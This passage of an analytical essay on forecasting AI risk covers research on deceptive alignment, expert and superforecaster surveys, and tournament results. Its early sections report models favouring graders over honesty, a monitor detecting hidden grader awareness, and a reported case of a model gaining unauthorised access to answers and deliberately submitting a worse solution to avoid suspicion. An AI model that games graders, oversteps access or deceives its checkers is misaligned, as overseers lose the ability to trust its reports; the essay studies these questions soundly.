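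The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

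| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. This is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a model that behaves well for the wrong reason, at least on some tasks. The early arguments about our first question, whether training can produce deceptive alignment, were made without this evidence.

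But a reward-seeking model is deceptively aligned only if it wants the grader's approval in order to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. It might instead want approval for its own sake. The method cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, because both do what the grader rewards. In terms of the 2019 conditions, the experiments support the idea that a model can learn about its training and act on this knowledge, but they do not show that o3 had a long-term aim or was waiting for oversight to end.

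Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They chose coding because they expected reward-seeking to be most pronounced there, so o3 may be less focused on the grader in ordinary conversation. Safety training might reduce the problem in a released model, but it might also teach the model that graders reward the appearance of good intentions. The model would then do better on tests without becoming safer.

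### Looking inside models

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could reveal aims that never appear in its answers. Højmark and colleagues describe several results from Anthropic. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model had evidently been using it to earn reward.

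Outside forecasters could not have got these signals by watching the models' behaviour. The signals are also more relevant to the question than test scores, because a model that passes every test may still differ internally from an honest one. But a model can be aware of a grader without planning to behave differently once the grader has gone. To measure how well a monitor detects such plans, researchers would have to test it on models known to have them, which again raises the question of whether artificial examples resemble real ones.

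According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has also reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This case shows that a model can deceive the people checking its work, but not that Mythos had any aim beyond the task.

### Why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

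*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict which traits will spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, growth) / average growth,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the trait tends to occur in answers that training makes more common.

Suppose that half of a model's answers have some trait. Answers with the trait earn a reward 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, and each training step makes rewarded answers 10% more common relative to unrewarded ones. The covariance between having the trait and an answer's growth factor is 0.005, and the average growth factor is 1.05. Dividing the first by the second shows that the trait's share rises by about half a percentage point in one step. If the reward rates stay the same, the share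 reaches 98% after 200 steps, although nobody rewarded the trait itself.

The paper's simplest experiment has the same structure. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and another trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, training could not change how common it was.

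This helps clarify the dispute over what training favours. A deceptive model that behaves exactly like an honest one earns the same reward, so the covariance between deception and reward is zero and reward favours neither. Deceptive aims would first have to appear in some form and then spread along with something that does earn reward, such as skill at working out what a grader will score highly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. That would fit the trend in o3. But to predict what will happen to a particular trait, researchers first need to measure how strongly it correlates with reward in the model they are training, and for deceptive aims that would require being able to detect them.

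### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Companies already have to judge whether their own models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about, which would include a model consistently hiding dangerous aims. The report based this on the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad results, the way it had trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

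Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how much they overlap. Suppose we start with a probability of 20% and each ground would halve the odds on its own. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 1.5%. If they all rely on the same ability to spot a misaligned model, it may fall only to 11%. Some overlap seems likely. For example, Anthropic's good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if it would have noticed any misalignment in them.

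In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

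The same doubt had already come up in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, which corresponds to the 95% in our example.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions. Their agreement with Anthropic is some evidence that the risk was low, but it rests largely on the same source as Anthropic's own conclusion, so we should not count the two as independent.

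The reason forecasters agree also matters, because two people can both call a risk low while disagreeing about whether a model is deceptive. Suppose one gives a 20% chance that it is and the other gives 2%, and both think that a deceptive model with its present abilities would have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimates of the risk are 0.1% and 0.01%, so both would call it low. If a later model's abilities raise the 0.5% to 50%, the estimates become 10% and 1%. Their disagreement about deception made little practical difference while the model was weak.

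In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and posts as evhub, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains "very worried" about future ones. Anthropic likewise lists as a limitation of its assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A forecaster may give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect models to stay honest, models to stay weak, or safeguards to work, and a survey that collects only the final probability will not show which.

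## What surveys of AI experts add

Anyone who surveys AI experts has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to turn thousands of answers into one number. These decisions can move a forecast by decades even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

### How answers become a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, such as NeurIPS. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that each participant saw only some of the questions, to keep the survey short. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year,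 whether or not the laboratory chose to.

Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

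In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, which again drew on people who had published at top venues.

The headline date comes from averaging the experts' fitted curves, so it differs from the median expert's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) redid the 2023 calculation in several ways. The choice of curve made little difference overall, though it distorted some answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Taking the mean rather than the median mattered more. For the automation of all occupations,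 the averaged curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but it doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority's curves stay low even in the distant future. For 2100, many of the probabilities are close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so the average of just under 50% describes few of the respondents.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, has fewer respondents, but each does more work. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and explained their answers in writing. For most numerical questions, each expert gives low, central and high estimates, and the institute reports the median of the central estimates. Superforecasters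 and members of the public answer the same questions. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, so adding more economists or computer scientists would probably not have changed the medians much.

### The same question in other words

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. The headline dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

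Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Adamczewski's medians for the raw answers show the same problem without any fitted curves.

| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
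|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

People who named a year put an even chance of AI doing every task 20 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. If the two milestones are really the same, the survey's median estimates of the chance of reaching it within 20 years are 50%, 30% and 2%. At least one of those medians must be 24 or more percentage points from the probability the evidence supports.

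Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have forecast when employers would use the machines, despite instructions not to.

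Respondents also estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the same people supplied both estimates.

Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers into a median date of 2073. This summarizes the answers fairly and stops readers from picking whichever date they prefer, but nothing suggests that AI is more likely to arrive in 2073 than in 2047 or 2116. The answers also varied by background, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting machines to master every task 11 years sooner than the others did. Studying in Asia is unlikely to give people evidence about this date, so the difference probably comes from their priors.

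Wording can matter even more for very unlikely events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in which some people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, with a median of 5%. Others gave it as odds of 1 in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Whatever the right answer is, at least one of these medians is wrong by a factor of more than 800. The examples may have had as much effect as the switch to odds, since a list of rare events could lead people to think of extinction as rare too.

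AI researchers who have thought about extinction before may be harder to sway. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing something as bad as human extinction. This effect is much smaller than that of replacing percentages with odds, but rewording a question is also a milder change.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

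LEAP asked what share of its panel would choose each description of progress (slow, moderate or rapid) at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would best match the rapid scenario, which is a different claim.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. A third expert, who sees a 51% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid" and otherwise expects nobody to, might answer 51%, the expected share, or 100%, the most likely one.

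After readers, including a writer who posts as titotal, pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed *Introducing LEAP*, which now also says that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors had defended the question because the organisers can observe its outcome and so reward accurate forecasts. The original reading would also be right if respondents gave expected shares and thought the panel would be unanimous in 2030. Unanimity is unlikely, though, because people disagree even about what AI can do today.

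Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected less progress had to treat "slow" as the nearest match. According to the same author, though, some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Two people could therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about both the present and the future.

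### Forecasts and outcomes

Several of LEAP's questions have numerical outcomes that leave less room for interpretation. On the questions below, AI reached or nearly reached the forecast level well before the forecast date.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
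| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result was less dramatic than it looks, because the test has only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or 5 problems solved. Before that, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so one lucky solution can make a forecast look much better or worse. But Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, and one or two problems would probably not explain a forecasting error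 that large.

The forecasts of task length show where many people went wrong. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest such task took people 1.5 hours. Growth to 3.4 hours by the end of the year would mean doubling about every seven months. METR's measure of tasks that AI completes half the time had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that pace 1.5 hours would become 6 by December, which is what Todd forecast. Most of the panel seems to have expected growth to slow. METR's next result, published before the survey closed, almost reached their year-end forecasts.

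Experts knew more than the public. The public's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%, which was even further from the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. By the tests described earlier, experts therefore had useful knowledge about these questions. But on task length, someone who extended the latest trend would probably have done better than the median expert.

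We should not count these misses as four separate pieces of evidence. The same models do well at mathematics and programming and bring in the revenue, so a single surprise about the pace of AI could explain most of the errors. Todd notes that most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

### A more optimistic crowd

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public for forecasts of 2025. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and 421 people took part. Most of those who had worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the respondents' median forecasts compared with the results as follows:

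| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
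| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on test scores, which had clear trends for them to extend. They were much less accurate on revenue, which they underestimated. It had been growing two- or threefold a year and then grew almost fivefold, so extending the trend would also have given too low a figure. They expected far more public concern than there was.

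The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting ability, and the answers depended partly on OpenAI's internal decisions, which most respondents had no information about.

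### Did the median hide the people who knew?

A median does not depend on how far the highest answers are above it. If a panel's median forecast was 30%, and a quarter of the panel learned something that raised their forecasts from 40% to 90%, the median would still be 30%. The record of LEAP's medians therefore does not show that everyone on the panel was equally wrong. In the December 2025 survey, for example, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a programming score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

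Company leaders also did better than the medians. Todd finds that they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Leaders have private information because they see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell. Their most important forecasts are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues cite leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and we cannot infer from leaders' success on nearer predictions how much further AI has to go.

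*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an unusually detailed set of optimistic forecasts. In it, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with its first year of results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

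The grade depends on how they average the results. When they grouped similar predictions together, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, but when they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the grouped figures, which are lower. Their graph of task lengths contained an error, so progress on that measure was 66% of the pace they published but 104% of the pace they intended. They overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best was 74.5%. But they underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the $18 billion they predicted.

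Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than many other forecasters underestimated it. In about a year, AI made the progress on FrontierMath that LEAP's median expert had expected to take five. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because FrontierMath was one of its worst forecasts. The results for 2025 also hardly test the scenario's boldest claims, which concern what happens after AI automates coding.

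When opinions on a question vary widely, somebody will turn out to have been close, even if nobody knew anything. If progress had stalled in 2025, the lowest quarter of LEAP's forecasters would have looked prescient, and we would be asking why we couldn't see their views in the median. We can easily pick out the optimists now, but to show that they knew more, we need a method that would have picked them out before the results came in.

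Choosing forecasters by their general outlook would not have worked in the AI Digest survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, who had a small, statistically insignificant advantage. One person's accuracy can also vary between questions. Todd's forecasts were better than most on task length and programming, but Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Todd also forecast $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

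Correcting the whole group's forecasts would have been more practical than picking out individual forecasters. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had scored the forecasts from its earlier tournament on risks to humanity's survival. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Anyone who read LEAP's programming forecasts that December could therefore have adjusted them upwards, though it would have been harder to know by how much. The same adjustment would have worsened the AI Digest's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. Earlier surveys were also evidence against adjusting upwards. Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in both.

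LEAP's medians probably hid some useful information, mainly in the forecasts of people who took the recent trend seriously. Todd recorded a 6-hour forecast for task length before the results came in, so that success at least does not depend on hindsight. But the optimists' success in predicting test scores is only a small reason to trust them more on whether AI will be dangerous.

### What a catastrophe forecast can mean

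In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about global catastrophes, in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for AI-related catastrophes.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

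The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

We can't learn soon from scoring these forecasts whether they are accurate. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.08%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0000006, but that outcome is only 1.009 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. We won't be able to test the 10% forecast for 2100 for most of the century unless the catastrophe happens.

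Comparing the two scenarios may be more useful than either set of numbers. If a respondent overstates small probabilities threefold, both figures will be three times too high but their ratio will be unaffected. The ratio is still only a belief, but respondents gave reasons for it that others can examine. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

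The panel also forecast some of those smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, or roughly 16% overall. We can score that forecast fairly soon. But respondents were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so a good score would not show that they could judge the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

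If we had no other information, the 10% would be a reasonable summary of what this panel believes about a world of rapid progress. A government can conclude from it that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, and that may be reason enough to prepare. But the government can't use the figure to calculate how much to spend, because it isn't a measured risk like the chance of a flood.

### What AI researchers think

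Large samples help much more with measuring what researchers think than with predicting what will happen, because respondents know their own opinions. If 2,778 randomly chosen researchers answer a yes-or-no question, the typical sampling error is at most about one percentage point. The main worry is then whether the people who replied resemble those who did not, and more replies do not necessarily fix that.

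In 2023, AI researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Politicians can use results like these to see whether such a policy has support in the field, without first deciding whether researchers are good forecasters.

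Repeated surveys can also show how opinion changes, especially if the same people answer each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who took part cannot explain these increases. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

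The spread of answers is at least as informative as the middle. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% thought their views on when machines would outperform people at every task did not differ much from a typical colleague's, and only 10% thought they differed a lot. But of those who estimated the chance of this happening within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

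## What superforecasters add

Most AI experts have no measured record as forecasters. Superforecasters do, but they earned it mostly on questions about elections, wars and treaties, looking ahead about a year at most. Their accuracy may carry over to AI if it comes from good habits, but if it comes from following well-reported news, it probably won't help with questions whose answers aren't in the news.

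### How superforecasters work

LEAP's panel includes 60 superforecasters, a title that doesn't require any knowledge of AI. Some earned it by being among the most accurate 2% in the IARPA tournaments, and the rest qualified through public tournaments held by Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasts.

In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explained how he forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He started with the question's wording, which counted cars at level 4 or above on a scale from SAE, an engineering association. He therefore had to forecast both whether the cars would be good enough and whether SAE would change its definition in the meantime. The organisers supplied a starting figure of 0.27% of trips for the last quarter of 2024. Mayland noticed that this covered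 only Waymo, which reports its numbers openly, while the final count might have to include Tesla, Uber and Lyft, which might not report theirs openly.

Then he looked for a base rate, or how often or how fast similar things have happened before. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and he thought self-driving taxis were just entering the quick part. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested the taxis' share was doubling every year. He also did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. The forecast could be too low if regulators stayed relaxed and Tesla turned many existing cars into taxis at once, or too high if an accident caused a backlash.

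Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Doubling 0.27% three times and six times gives the same numbers, so after all this checking he expected the trend to continue. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suspects that experts expect self-driving cars to spread as fast as AI improves, whereas he expects companies to lose time expanding city by city and dealing with each regulator.

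Superforecasters also revise their forecasts often, and part of the benefit comes from accounting for the passage of time alone. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening this year and is equally likely in either half. If it has not happened by July, the chance that it will happen by December is 25%, and anyone who still says 40% should expect a worse score. The rest of the benefit comes from responding to news, which is plentiful on most geopolitical questions.

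Mayland's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems goes beyond the public record. By his count, the seven problems had been around for about a hundred years on average and mathematicians had solved one, which is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. The six open problems add 30 problem-years over the five years to the end of 2030. At the past rate, that implies about a 4% chance of another solution, but Mayland's forecast was 40%. To get from 4% to 40%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about fifteen times as likely to appear if a solution is coming as if one is not.

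Mayland couldn't say how relevant AI's scores on maths tests were. He considered the general pace of AI progress, but the biggest factor in his forecast was Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. He therefore had to judge how far to believe Hassabis, a role he described to the interviewer as essentially that of a "bullshit filter".

Using a remark like Hassabis's is a legitimate way for outsiders to get at private information, and Mayland did better than the panel by doing so. But the remark is only one signal. If sixty superforecasters have all read it, averaging their forecasts evens out differences in their opinions of Hassabis but doesn't show whether he was right. He was roughly right about the timing and the problem, Navier–Stokes, although another company got there first.

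### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-term questions. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, teams read one another's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

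The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians in the first two rows below. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
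|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups' forecasts differed most on AI, measured in percentage points. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite months of argument and financial rewards for persuading others.

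If two honest people have different evidence, hearing each other out should change their forecasts. This hardly happened, perhaps because neither side had much evidence that the other lacked, or because they had such evidence but the format kept them from sharing it.

The format was poor. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

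But several results suggest that there was little evidence to pass on. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing how language models work is little help in forecasting nuclear war, so the pattern looks more like a general view of how dangerous the world is. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 indicators for the next few years, and disagreed about what would come afterwards. One superforecaster wrote that neither group seemed to know much about the subject that he didn't already know, and wondered whether it was "the blind leading the blind" when people did change their minds.

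The same person did help one colleague, who could not see how an AI could ever understand causes. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. The colleague began to think the problem might be solvable, which shows that argument can change someone's view without new evidence.

The results also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Everybody also received background material listing seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. A shared list can pull a group towards the same number. One participant thought people avoided forecasts above 10%, the highest figure on the list, for fear of looking extreme.

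A survey after the tournament tested whether the two groups disagreed mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%. Assuming the same arrival date therefore narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

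Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more if they were right. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That would support the lower estimates if people who can predict opinions can also predict catastrophes, but nobody yet knows whether they can. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had been talking to for years.

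### A second attempt at persuasion

The institute tried again with 22 people and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The worried group, made up of experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

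They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

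This is better evidence than the tournament that the disagreement was not caused by a lack of discussion, because a small group had time to explain their views. It also shows that the two sides could not name any observation from the next several years that would settle most of the dispute. Because their starting points were so different, they could have the same evidence, understand each other perfectly and still disagree by a factor of more than 150.

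The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do great harm but doubted that the harm would come so soon or be so extreme.

### Thirty-eight settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute analysed these 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about how well AI would do on particular tests.

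| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

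Both groups expected slower progress, superforecasters especially. Some of these forecasts also had little to do with the future. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert predicted $65 million. GPT-4 probably cost around $60 million, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, so the best answer was already available to people at OpenAI but not to anyone else.

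Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about green technology, and their forecasts were more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected less change than experts in AI, but there their caution made them less accurate. Neither group forecast both fast progress in AI and slow progress in green technology, as a group that knew which would move fast would have done.

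The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend, so their lead over the public doesn't show that they had special information.

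The questions suited such rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the rules use only public figures, so on this set the average participant's knowledge added no accuracy beyond what the rules achieved.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. As with the random guessers, the gain may have come entirely from removing noise.

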